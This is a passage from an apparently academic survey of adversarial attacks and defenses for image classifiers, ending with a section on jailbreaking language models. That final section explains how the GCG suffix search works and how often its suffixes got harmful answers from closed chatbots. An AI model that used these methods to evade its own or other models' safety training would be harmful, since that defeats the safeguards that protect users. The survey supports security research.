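These shortened recordings only approximate the log that a much more efficient attack might leave. They aren't working attacks, because the full attacks typically needed hundreds or thousands of queries and nobody could have found the final image from just ten. Still, the results at ten queries differ greatly between attacks, depending on how far apart the remaining images are.

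The second test simulated an attacker who learns the exact gradient from each query and can therefore run a white-box algorithm with one query per step. With the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, attacks took 6.3 queries on average, and Blacklight detected all of them. With projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps along the gradient and stays within the perturbation limit, attacks took 3.1 queries, and Blacklight detected 81% of them.

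Li and colleagues don't explain the missing 19%. Some runs may have finished in one or two steps, and large steps can also break the fingerprints. If an attack moves every pixel value by the full 0.05, or about 13 on the scale of 0 to 255, about a quarter of the values round differently with rounding steps of 50. If these changes were independent, a window of 20 values would survive unchanged only 0.3% of the time. More windows survive in real photographs, because neighboring values in smooth areas tend to cross a rounding edge together. Even so, a fingerprint probably doesn't reliably link an original to a finished adversarial example.

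The perfect-gradient attacker closely resembles a transfer attacker with a very good surrogate. Both follow a gradient for a few steps, but the transfer attacker submits only the last image. Blacklight would flag that image only at its false alarm rate, which was below 0.1% in the tests by Li and colleagues. The detection rate can therefore still be high at three queries and then drop sharply at one, because there is no pair to compare.

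### Training on other models' adversarial examples

Both teams recommended ensemble adversarial training against the attacks their detectors can't catch. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the method in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) after finding a flaw in ordinary adversarial training.

In ordinary adversarial training, the defender makes adversarial examples against the model as it learns and trains it to label them correctly. On large datasets, defenders saved computing time by making each example with a single gradient step. A model can reduce its training error on these examples by becoming robust. It can also do so without becoming robust, by developing sharp curves in its error surface near the training images, so that a single gradient step no longer produces a strong adversarial example.

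Tramèr and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained version of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Single-step adversarial examples made with the model's own weights caused an error rate of 26.6%, while those made on an Inception v4 network without adversarial training caused 36.3%. An attacker without the weights therefore did better than one who had them and used the same method.

Their remedy was to generate some of the training examples using other models, whose weights stay fixed. The model in training can't weaken these examples, so it has to learn to classify them. They also proved a bound on the trained model's error under a future transfer attack, which holds if the model resists the attacks used in training and the new attack is not "much stronger" on average. Their best network won the first round of a 2017 defense competition, in which rival teams attacked it without access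 to its weights.

### The CIFAR-10 transfer test and natural errors

Chen and colleagues applied this training to a 50-layer ResNet, a common type of image classifier. They made the training examples with the fast gradient sign method on three other ResNets and on the model itself. For the test, they made adversarial examples with the same limit of 0.05 on a fourth ResNet that they had not used for the training examples. This surrogate was trained on the same data as the target, which helps the attacker.

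| Target model | Error on unaltered images | Fast gradient sign, untargeted | Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | Carlini–Wagner, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.8% | 73.8% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| After ensemble adversarial training | 14.6% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 1.0% |

On the plain model, attacks using one query succeeded up to 73.8% of the time, about five times the rate that the surrogate trained around a single photograph achieved with 8,192 queries. No detector can push the success rate below the transfer rate, so most untargeted attacks would still have succeeded against a perfect one.

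The defended model's 14.4% is slightly lower than its error rate on unaltered images. Chen and colleagues attacked the whole test set, so the success rates appear to include images that the model misclassifies without any attack. If so, the fast gradient sign method did not raise the defended model's error rate, and the Carlini–Wagner attack raised it by only 1.8 points. Assuming that natural errors remain errors after the attack, the two untargeted attacks fooled the plain model on about 72% and 56% of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly, and the defended model on about 0% and 2%.

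A similar check works for the targeted attack. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so if natural errors were spread evenly, the defended model would give any particular wrong label to about 1.6% of unaltered images. The attack's measured success rate of 1.0% is no better than that. On the plain model, evenly spread errors would account for only 0.9 percentage points of the attack's 18.8% success rate.

The defense also almost doubled natural errors. As a result, the defended model makes fewer errors overall only when fast gradient sign attacks account for more than about 10% of the inputs. An error that an attacker chose may do much more harm than an accidental one, in which case the defense is worthwhile at a lower share. But the defended model is the easier target for an attacker who will accept any misclassified photograph. Chen and colleagues note that such an attacker could submit ordinary photographs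 to the plain model and expect an error within about 13 attempts. The attacker would need only about seven on the defended model, and a detector would find no near-copies among them.

The test attacks were also similar to the training attacks. The defender trained on fast gradient sign examples from ResNets, and the attacker used the same method on another ResNet with the same perturbation limit. The defender did not train on the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the surrogate was still closely related to the networks used in training. The guarantee of Tramèr and colleagues covers roughly this situation.

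The detector was still needed alongside ensemble adversarial training, because the Boundary Attack still succeeded on 95% of images against the defended model. It set off an average of 391 alarms. The best NES attack succeeded on only 17% of images, and the attack using a surrogate trained around one photograph succeeded on 5%.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues paired Blacklight with their own version of this training. They combined three networks of different designs into one classifier and trained it on adversarial examples from projected gradient descent. The only transfer attack they tested, the 2016 method of Papernot and colleagues, then had a success rate of 0%. That method trains its surrogate on the target's answers. Li and colleagues don't report how the training affected ordinary accuracy, so readers can't weigh the protection against any lost accuracy, as they can in the test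 above. A rate of exactly zero suggests that they excluded natural errors.

### Stronger transfer attacks

Later attacks test the condition in the guarantee. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) first investigated why defended ImageNet models had resisted transfer. They mapped which parts of a picture most influenced each model's answer. Three ordinary classifiers relied on similar regions, while four defended ones relied on different regions. An adversarial example optimized on an ordinary surrogate closely fits the surrogate's regions, so it tends to fail on a defended model.

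Their attack loosens this fit by looking for one altered image x′ that still fools the surrogate after small shifts:

maximize Σ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x′)), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

J is the surrogate's error, Tᵢⱼ moves the image by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, and the weights wᵢⱼ can favor small shifts. With shifts of up to ten pixels each way, every step would require 441 gradients. But convolutional networks, the type used here, respond almost identically to slightly shifted images, so the attacker can compute one gradient and blur it with the weights. This takes hardly more work than an ordinary attack.

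Dong and colleagues tested eight defenses that had previously resisted transfer attacks, including three networks trained with ensemble adversarial training. Their best attack fooled the eight defenses 82% of the time on average, without any queries.

Newer figures for individual networks show that the average over eight does not hide a good result for ensemble adversarial training. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports an attack that uses ordinary Inception v3 and v4 networks as surrogates. It fooled two Inception v3 models with ensemble adversarial training 89.5% and 90.0% of the time, and an Inception-ResNet v2 model 82.5% of the time. Without the paper's new component, the attack's success rates were 80.0%, 78.5% and 69.3%. The first two targets share their architecture with one of the surrogates, which probably helped the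 attack. Four other defenses in the same test did only slightly better on average, with the attack fooling them between 78.1% and 85.1% of the time.

Ensemble adversarial training doesn't prevent transfer attacks on ImageNet, at least for untargeted attacks and the networks that researchers usually test. If a company hosted one of these networks behind a perfect detector, an attacker who sent a single image would still succeed more than 80% of the time. That rate is higher than the one Chen and colleagues measured on their plain CIFAR-10 model, although the two datasets aren't directly comparable.

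These results do not rule out the defense. The tests used established defended networks, and a defender could train a new one on examples from the newer attacks. PubDef, a later defense that trains against transfer from public models, extends this idea. The guarantee would again cover only attacks not much stronger than those in the training set, so the defender would have to retrain as attacks improved. The high rates also do not apply to targeted attacks, for which the only figure here is the 1.0% on CIFAR-10.

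Papers on detectors have been slow to reflect this. Ali and colleagues still write that ensemble training mitigated transfer attacks, and they name only query-based attacks as its weakness.

### Newer detectors

Most recent work on detectors has tried to stop adaptive querying and reduce false alarms. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) link each new query to the most similar earlier ones, so that the queries of one attack form a branching graph. They use a statistical score to pick out suspicious graphs, then a neural network to classify those graphs by shape. The adaptive attack of Feng, Fawaz and colleagues succeeded about 4% of the time against this detector, compared with 78% against Blacklight. The new detector raised false alarms on 0.04% of queries. The paper's threat model limits the attacker to generating adversarial examples by querying the target, which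 excludes transfer attacks.

Ali and colleagues describe two other recent designs. GWAD classifies the pattern of differences between consecutive queries. AdvQDet represents images using an adapted version of CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and their captions, and looks for a close match among stored queries.

Lee and colleagues focused on false positives. They mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 stills from video cameras. Blacklight detected 91% of the attack queries on ImageNet, but its false positive rate was 42%, mostly because of the camera stills. Tuning its settings removed the false positives but cut detection to 54%. Their own detector collects at least 15 similar queries and then tests whether the model's confidence scores are correlated over time, as they would be when each query builds on the last answer. It detected 100% of the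 attack queries on ImageNet, after rounding, with a false positive rate of 6%.

| Detector | What sets off an alarm | Queries before the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | small average distance to 50 neighbors | 52 to 54 |
| Blacklight | more than 25 of 50 hashes match one stored image | 2 to 7 for most attacks |
| Query Provenance Analysis | a suspicious graph of linked queries | about 18 for one attack on ImageNet |
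| GWAD | a pattern in the changes between queries | works best with a history of 256 |
| AdvQDet | one stored image with a similar description | about 3 |
| Lee and colleagues | at least 15 similar queries with correlated scores | about 20 on CIFAR-10, 45 on ImageNet |

Detectors that wait for more evidence can tell a camera from an attacker, but they also let the attacker make more queries before being detected. Lee and colleagues require 15 similar queries, which is more than either perfect-gradient attack needed on average.

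Lee and colleagues discuss transfer attacks but set them aside. They argue that a surrogate needs training data much like the target's and that training one for a dataset like ImageNet is expensive. This argument is weak for image classifiers because attackers can often download a surrogate instead of training one. Lee and colleagues used a freely downloadable ImageNet classifier in their experiments.

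None of these papers systematically tests stateful defenses against transfer attacks, a gap that Ali and colleagues point out. A detector would predictably miss a single transferred image if its store held nothing similar. Tests on photographs that another customer has already submitted, such as widely shared news pictures, would be more informative. A store shared across customers would contain the original, so the first transferred copy could set off an alarm if the detector matched the two despite the changes.

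AdvQDet might even defeat the attack in that situation. According to Ali and colleagues, it answers a flagged query with the label it stored for the most similar earlier image, so the attacker would receive the original image's label. But if the altered image arrived first, AdvQDet would store the wrong label and could return it to an honest customer who later submitted the original.

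## Experiments on how often attacks transfer between image classifiers

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that measured transfer rates range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the surrogate, the target and the dataset. The rates also depend heavily on the attacker's goal and on how much the attacker may change the image.

### Any wrong label or a chosen one

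Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared untargeted and targeted attacks on five ImageNet classifiers (three ResNets of different depths, GoogLeNet and VGG-16). They picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, optimized an attack on each photograph against one model, the surrogate, and tested the results on the other four. Untargeted attacks succeeded 61% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair of models. Targeted attacks produced the chosen label every time on the surrogate, but at most 4% of the time on any other model.

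Part of the reason is geometric. The researchers plotted each model's labels on a plane through one photograph, with one axis along VGG-16's gradient and the other in a random direction. The area with the correct label had a similar outline for all five models, so a change large enough to leave that area in one model usually left it in the others too. Farther out, the models gave different labels. No model used more than 21 of the 1,000 labels on the plane, so an attacker moving within it could not have reached most target labels.

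Targeted attacks have improved a great deal since then. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 transfer attacks under the same conditions, usually with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. One of them, L2T, picks a new combination of image transformations at every step. In targeted tests on seven other undefended models, it produced the chosen label on 41.5% to 93.6% of images. Success depends on the attack, however, and another targeted attack, SU, reached at most 13.6% on the same models. In a different experiment, Suya and colleagues measured a targeted transfer rate of 0.2%.

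L2T's targeted rate was below 3% on four of the five defended models, including one with adversarial training. OPS, an attack that uses random transformations and noise, reached 36% to 70% on all five, even though it did worse than L2T on the undefended models. A low targeted rate against a defended model may therefore only mean that the tester chose the wrong attack.

### Perturbation size

Liu and colleagues allowed large changes, with a root-mean-square change to pixel values of about 23 on the scale of 0 to 255, while many newer tests let no value change by more than 16. Images with a root-mean-square change below 2 still fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly. A single long step along VGG-16's gradient could fool ResNet-152 on every photograph, but some photographs needed a root-mean-square change of about 81, which is hard to miss.

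In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested 30 transfer attacks and found that all of them succeeded more often as the limit on changes to the image rose. Most improved at a similar pace. The exceptions were four that try to add recognizable features of another class instead of irregular noise. On a photograph of a dam, these four failed at a tight limit, while an ordinary attack changed the label to "groyne", a similar-looking structure. At a looser limit, one of the four covered the dam with bubble-like patterns and changed the label to "bubble". The four are among the best attacks at loose limits but fall behind at tight ones, so a ranking of attacks applies only to the limit used in the test.

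Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum ran OPS with a limit of 4 against 68 undefended ImageNet models in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). On average, the models mislabeled 68% of the images, up from 24% without an attack. With a limit of 16, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 96% on seven undefended models. The two tests used different surrogates and targets, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

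### Overfitting to the surrogate

An attack can overfit its surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data. The table shows untargeted success rates from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a limit of 16. Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters, while vision transformers compare patches from across the image.

| Attack | The surrogate itself | Three other convolutional networks | Four vision transformers |
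|---|---|---|---|
| One large step (fast gradient sign method) | 49% | 45% | 16% |
| Ten small steps | 100% | 29% | 12% |
| Ten small steps with momentum | 100% | 50% | 23% |
| MEF | 99% | 94% | 82% |
| OPS | 100% | 99% | 95% |

Ten small steps fool the surrogate almost every time but transfer less often than one crude step. Momentum reduces this overfitting by averaging over past steps. At each step, the attacker adds the new gradient, scaled to a standard size, to a running total m:

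m ← μ · m + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

J is the surrogate's error, and μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. The attack then moves the image in the direction given by the signs of m. Directions that recur build up in m and outweigh those that appear only once.

MEF looks for images at which the surrogate's error stays high even after small changes to the image. Such an image is more likely to fool a different model than one that stops working when it is changed slightly. For a similar reason, other attacks compute the gradient on resized, rotated or shuffled copies of the image.

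Zheng and colleagues found that several momentum attacks worked best with ten steps and got worse with more, because old gradients accumulated and moved the image in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks failed to beat VMI-FGSM, an earlier momentum attack, and blamed unfair comparisons in the original papers.

An attacker who switches from plain small steps to OPS raises the average success rate on the vision transformers from 12% to 95% and still sends one query per image.

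### Several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues raised targeted transfer by optimizing each image against four of their five models and testing it on the fifth. The attacker maximizes the logarithm of the average probability that the four surrogates give to the chosen label t:

maximize log [ ¼ · Σ Pᵢ(t | x′) ]

When the researchers used four surrogates instead of one, the targeted success rate on the fifth model rose from at most 4% to 11% on GoogLeNet, 24% on VGG-16 and between 38% and 46% on the ResNets. Each ResNet target had two other ResNets among its surrogates, which may have helped. The changes to the images were also larger, with a root-mean-square size of about 30, but larger changes had not helped with a single surrogate. Untargeted attacks with four surrogates succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, with smaller changes than single-surrogate attacks had used.

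Using several surrogates also helps attacks transfer to models of a different kind from the surrogates. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding three convolutional networks to the ResNet-50 raised the average success rate on the four vision transformers from 23% to 54%. Zheng and colleagues tried 98 paired attacks. The best, which succeeded 78.5% of the time on average, combined several surrogates with an attack that transforms different blocks of the image separately.

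### What makes a good surrogate

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) found that, across a range of linear and nonlinear classifiers, transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is to attack in general and how complex the surrogate is. An attacker can only choose the surrogate, and an obvious strategy is to pick one with the same architecture as the target.

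Architecture does not reliably predict whether an attack will transfer. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, untargeted examples made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, slightly more often than those made on ResNet-152 (82%) or ResNet-101 (79%). Zheng and colleagues tested all 144 pairings of 12 models from four families. Attacks transferred noticeably within every family, but they also transferred well between ConvNeXt, a convolutional family, and Swin, a transformer family. The similarity between the adversarial changes made on each model was a better predictor, but an attacker has to query the target to measure this.

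Zheng and colleagues also found that attacks transfer better between models trained in the same way. This matters most when the target was adversarially trained, because the usual benchmarks use undefended models as surrogates.

### Robust models as surrogates

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) assembled 36 architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They tested transfer from eight smaller surrogate models to sixteen larger targets, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a limit of 16. Fenaux and colleagues ran a broader test with 181 models and nine attacks. They took their defended models from a public collection of robust classifiers and used a limit of 4 on ImageNet.

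The table shows how often the targets gave a wrong label on ImageNet. The figures for the study by Fenaux and colleagues are averages over the nine attacks, using the defended surrogate of medium robustness.

| Surrogate | Target | Awad and colleagues (limit 16) | Fenaux and colleagues (limit 4) | Fenaux and colleagues, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 67.1% | 57.4% | 24.2% |
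| Robust | Standard | 73.4% | 32.4% | 24.2% |
| Standard | Robust | 51.9% | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| Robust | Robust | 86.8% | 32.6% | 28.3% |

Both studies found that robust surrogates work better than standard ones against robust targets. In the study by Fenaux and colleagues, standard surrogates added only 1.7 percentage points to the robust targets' error rate, while robust surrogates added 4.2. On CIFAR-10, where the limit was 8, the average increase was 2.5 points with standard surrogates and 9.0 with robust ones, and the best attack added 17.2 points. The surrogate's level of robustness mattered little, as long as it had some defense.

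Awad and colleagues found robust surrogates better against standard targets too, but Fenaux and colleagues found them much worse. The studies' different limits may explain this if robust surrogates tend to produce changes that resemble real features, since such changes need a higher limit to work. The studies also used different attacks. One of the nine, LGV, did well against standard targets even with a robust surrogate, perhaps because it first retrains the surrogate in a way that undoes some of its robustness.

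The small effects at tight limits are encouraging for query-counting defenses. In the study by Fenaux and colleagues, no attack raised the average error rate of the defended ImageNet models by more than 8.2 percentage points. If the images that these models misclassify without an attack stay misclassified, that is about 11% of the images they would otherwise classify correctly. A perfect detector could protect the rest. The figures at a limit of 16 suggest that this would not hold against larger changes to the images.

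### Does it help to know whether the target is defended?

Since the best surrogate depends on whether the target is defended, a company might want to keep this secret. Fenaux and colleagues measured the value of secrecy with a game. The defender chooses a defended or an undefended target, the attacker chooses a defended or an undefended surrogate, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. These are the payoffs on ImageNet for VNI-FGSM, another momentum attack:

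| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who has to announce the choice does best with a defended model. The attacker then picks a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. In secret, the defender can do slightly better by choosing at random. Let q be the probability of an undefended target. The defender picks q so that both surrogates give the attacker the same payoff:

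58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, so disclosure costs the defender 0.34 percentage points.

Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, disclosure hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security. But the effect is small, partly because the attacker's best guess is nearly always "defended". The harm comes from revealing which model is in use. The defender could safely publish the odds of using each model, because at those odds neither surrogate gives the attacker an advantage.

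The choice of surrogate affects the expected error rate far more than disclosure does. Letting the attacker use defended surrogates raised that rate by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 points on ImageNet, so benchmarks that use only undefended surrogates can make robust models look safer than they are.

### PubDef: training against public surrogates

In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed a defense against the attacks that query limits miss. They assume the company keeps its model's weights secret and uses other measures to stop query-based attacks. They also assume the attacker can download any public model for the same task and run any known attack on it, but can't train or fine-tune a surrogate. Such an attack needs few resources and little expertise.

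The attacker's choice is then a pair: one public model and one attack algorithm. In the simplest version of the resulting game, the defender trains a separate model against each pair and picks one at random for each input. With four public models and one algorithm, the best strategies on both sides left the defender with 73.0% accuracy. A single model trained against all four did much better, with an accuracy between 90.4% and 96.3% depending on the attacker's surrogate. Its training minimizes

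L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ · L(f(xᵢ), y)

L is the error of the model f on an image with correct label y, xᵢ is the adversarial example from the i-th pair, and πᵢ is how often the defender expects that pair. There is no known efficient way to find the ideal weights, but drawing one pair at random at each training step worked about as well as more elaborate schemes.

The choice of public models to train against mattered more. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted the models by training method: ordinary training, adversarial training with a limit on the largest pixel change, adversarial training with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, and training against corruptions such as blur. They trained against one model from each group, except on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where they used three models because public models trained with the Euclidean limit were hard to find. Training against all 24 public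 models raised accuracy under attack by about one point and lowered accuracy without an attack by about the same amount.

They then tested 11 attacks on each of the 24 public models and reported accuracy under the most successful of the 264 combinations. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of correctly classified images that the attack turned into errors. This calculation assumes that images misclassified without the attack are still misclassified with it.

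| Dataset and model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no defense | 80.4% | 0.0% | 100% |
| ImageNet, best adversarially trained model | 63.0% | 36.2% | 43% |
| ImageNet, PubDef | 78.5% | 62.3% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, best adversarially trained model | 85.3% | 68.8% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 8% |

If a company combined PubDef with a perfect detector, an attacker with the best public surrogate would still turn about one in five correct ImageNet answers into errors. But accuracy on unaltered images would fall by only two percentage points, compared with 17 for adversarial training.

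The defense generalizes well to new surrogates if they resemble the ones used in training. On ImageNet, a version with slightly different training weights had 70.6% accuracy under the attacks used in training and 63.0% under the strongest of all 264 attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. Attacks that used four surrogates at once did no better than attacks that used the best single surrogate.

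PubDef protects less well against types of surrogate left out of its training. When Sitawarin and colleagues left out the corruption-trained group of surrogates, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack dropped from 88.6% to 56.9%, below that of ordinary adversarial training. Leaving out the group with Euclidean adversarial training instead reduced accuracy to 60.1%. In each case, the most successful attack came from the missing group. The defender therefore has to anticipate how the attacker's surrogate was trained. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a well-funded attacker could probably get around PubDef by training a private surrogate.

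PubDef also relies heavily on other defenses. An attacker who has the model's weights can reduce its accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, an attack using 1,000 queries reduced its accuracy to 8.8%. Adding random noise to every input raised accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, but lowered accuracy on unattacked images to 88.9%.

### How test design shifts the rates

Many published transfer rates include natural errors, which are mistakes the classifier would make without an attack. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using only photographs that all five models classified correctly. Wang and colleagues count every wrong label. Their adversarially trained target mislabeled about 40% of images under both the weakest attack and many stronger ones, so most of that figure probably reflects natural errors. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) also counts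 every wrong label. Fenaux and colleagues report the error rate without an attack. In one of their tests, defended ImageNet models mislabeled 29.3% of the altered images, but the attack accounted for only 0.9 percentage points of that.

Choosing the best attack after seeing the results also raises the rate. With undefended ImageNet surrogates and targets, the nine attacks in that study added 33 points to the error rate on average, but the best added 47 and the worst fewer than two. The PubDef figures are for an attacker who knows which of 264 combinations works best. Sitawarin and colleagues justify this by noting that a few queries can identify a good surrogate. A strict zero-query attacker can't make those queries and has to rely on published benchmarks. The choice of photographs matters less. Zheng and colleagues found almost no change in average success rates across five random sets of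 1,000.

In most of these experiments, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same images, which a real attacker may not have. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) reports attacks with four ImageNet surrogates on models trained on other datasets. The basic version of the attack reduced a bird classifier's accuracy to 29%, but a house-number classifier was still 86% accurate. Using four surrogates instead of one helped in this setting too.

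Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai's image-recognition service without knowing its training data or model type. Of the targeted examples made using four surrogates, 76% got labels unrelated to the true content, and 18% got labels close to the target label. With VGG-16 as the only surrogate, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged the labels by eye because Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's.

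An attacker may not need a public model or a large dataset. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, assumed an attacker who can't query the target and has only a few dozen images of the relevant kind. They trained small networks to reconstruct images and used those networks as surrogates. On Clarifai's celebrity-recognition service, the resulting adversarial examples cut average accuracy to 15.4%, about as low as examples made on a ready-made face-recognition model did.

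## Experiments on jailbreak suffixes moved from open to closed language models

An attacker who wants a language model to answer a forbidden request doesn't have to hide the added text, so no perturbation limit ε applies. But a model reads text as tokens (words and word fragments), and an attacker can't shift a token slightly along a gradient, as they can with a pixel value. They can only swap it for another token. Automatic searches for jailbreaks had little success until *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).

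### How greedy coordinate gradient works

The attacker adds a suffix of 20 tokens to a harmful request and keeps changing the tokens until an open model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The search minimizes the loss

L(x) = −log p(y* | x)

where x is the request with its suffix and y* is the desired opening, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A model that begins this way usually goes on to provide the forbidden content. The restatement keeps the search on topic, because a suffix that only had to produce the word "Sure" could do so by making the model drop the request and tell a joke.

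Each step of the search has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each of the 20 positions. This gives a rough estimate of how much each possible swap would help.
2. Keep the 256 most promising swaps at each position, or 5,120 in all.
3. Draw 512 of these at random and compute the actual loss for each.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss and begin again.

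An earlier method, AutoPrompt, picks one position in advance at each step and tests swaps only there. This small difference from GCG greatly affected the success rate. GCG made Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, write an exact harmful sentence 57% of the time, while AutoPrompt succeeded 3% of the time.

To find one suffix s that works for many requests r₁, r₂, … on several models, the attacker adds up the losses:

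minimize Σₘ Σⱼ Lₘ(rⱼ + s)

Here Lₘ is the loss on model m. The attacker limits the size of the individual gradients before summing them, and adds a new request only when the suffix works on the earlier ones. The surrogates must split text into the same tokens so that their gradients refer to the same token choices, but the target model can split it differently.

Zou and colleagues used 25 requests, two or four surrogate models, and 500 steps. With four surrogates, this meant up to 25.6 million loss computations, all on the attacker's own hardware.

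### Transfer to five commercial models

For the transfer tests, the researchers made two suffixes on Vicuna 7B and 13B, two sizes of an open chatbot. They made a third on both Vicunas and both sizes of another chatbot, Guanaco. They joined the three into one long suffix and tested all four on 388 harmful requests that they hadn't used to make the suffixes.

| What the attacker sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
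|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The third and fourth rows give transfer rates in the strict sense, for an attacker who fixes a suffix in advance and sends each request once. (For PaLM 2, however, the researchers drew eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied.) In the second row, the attacker has to see the results to know which of the two suffixes is better. In the last row, which contains the figures the paper emphasizes, the attacker can send each request up to four times. For this row, the paper's text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and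 53.6% for GPT-4, slightly higher than the rates in its table.

A limit of one query per request would therefore have cut the success rate on GPT-4 from 46.9% to 34.5% or less, depending on the suffix. The four attempts also repeat the same request with different endings, so a stateful defense for text could compare near-copies from the second attempt onward. On GPT-3.5, an attacker limited to one query could still have succeeded 79.6% of the time by using the long suffix. That suffix did worse on GPT-4 than the shorter ones in the table because GPT-4 often replied with a question about what the long string meant, which an attacker couldn't discover without querying the target.

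The suffixes also tended to succeed on the same requests. If they had worked independently, at least one of three suffixes with the GPT-4 rates in the table would have succeeded on 65% of requests. The measured rate with all four was 47%. Because of this overlap, the formula for repeated candidates overestimates the success rate.

The attack worked on Claude 2 for eight of the 388 requests, or 2.1%. Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface partly explained the low rate, although the programming interface had no such filter. They got a harmful answer from Claude 2 by first playing a word game that replaced key terms in the request, but this took an extra message. On GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rephrasing each request that had failed, and nearly all of them then worked.

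GCG can overfit its surrogates, as image attacks do. In the run with four surrogates, transfer to closed models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, while the loss on the surrogates leveled off. The researchers kept the suffix with the lowest loss, so stopping earlier might have given higher transfer rates, although the best stopping point can't be identified from the surrogates alone.

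### The surrogate's kinship with the target

Vicuna's developers trained it on answers from ChatGPT, which makes it in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers transfer especially well between a model and its copies, and Zou and colleagues suggest that the same effect explains much of their success against GPT-3.5. If so, their low success rate on Claude 2 may only mean that they had no surrogate resembling it.

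To test this idea, researchers made suffixes on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's answers. These suffixes transferred better than those made on other surrogates. But the reported rate is an average over several closed models, so it doesn't show whether the suffixes transferred better to Claude in particular.

Vicuna was trained on an OpenAI model's outputs, but that can't explain all of the results, because the suffix optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco worked more often on Claude 1 than on GPT-4. Adding Guanaco to the surrogate models seems to have raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, but the researchers made only one suffix this way, so the difference could be luck.

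### A replication on 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested whether GCG suffixes transfer reliably. They made three suffixes with each of three sets of surrogates from the original GCG paper and tried them on 13 open models. For each model, they measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers to 25 requests, then averaged the increase over the three suffixes from each set.

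Six of the models had received preference training for safety, in which developers collect judgments about which of two answers is better and train the model to produce the preferred kind. Suffixes barely transferred to these six, and the average increase was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling 7B. The other seven had learned to refuse, if at all, by imitating example answers. Suffixes transferred to some of them, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but often failed on others, such as OpenChat 3.5.

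Using preference-trained models as surrogates didn't help. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B Chat failed on the 13B version and vice versa. Often the search had failed even on the model used to make the suffix. Suffixes made directly on the 13B model raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of four percentage points, and two of the three had no effect after up to 24 hours of computation. The two papers' results differ even for attacks with full access to the weights. On Llama 2 7B Chat, Zou and colleagues reported an 88% success rate for a suffix on the requests used to make it, while Meade and colleagues found low and highly variable rates.

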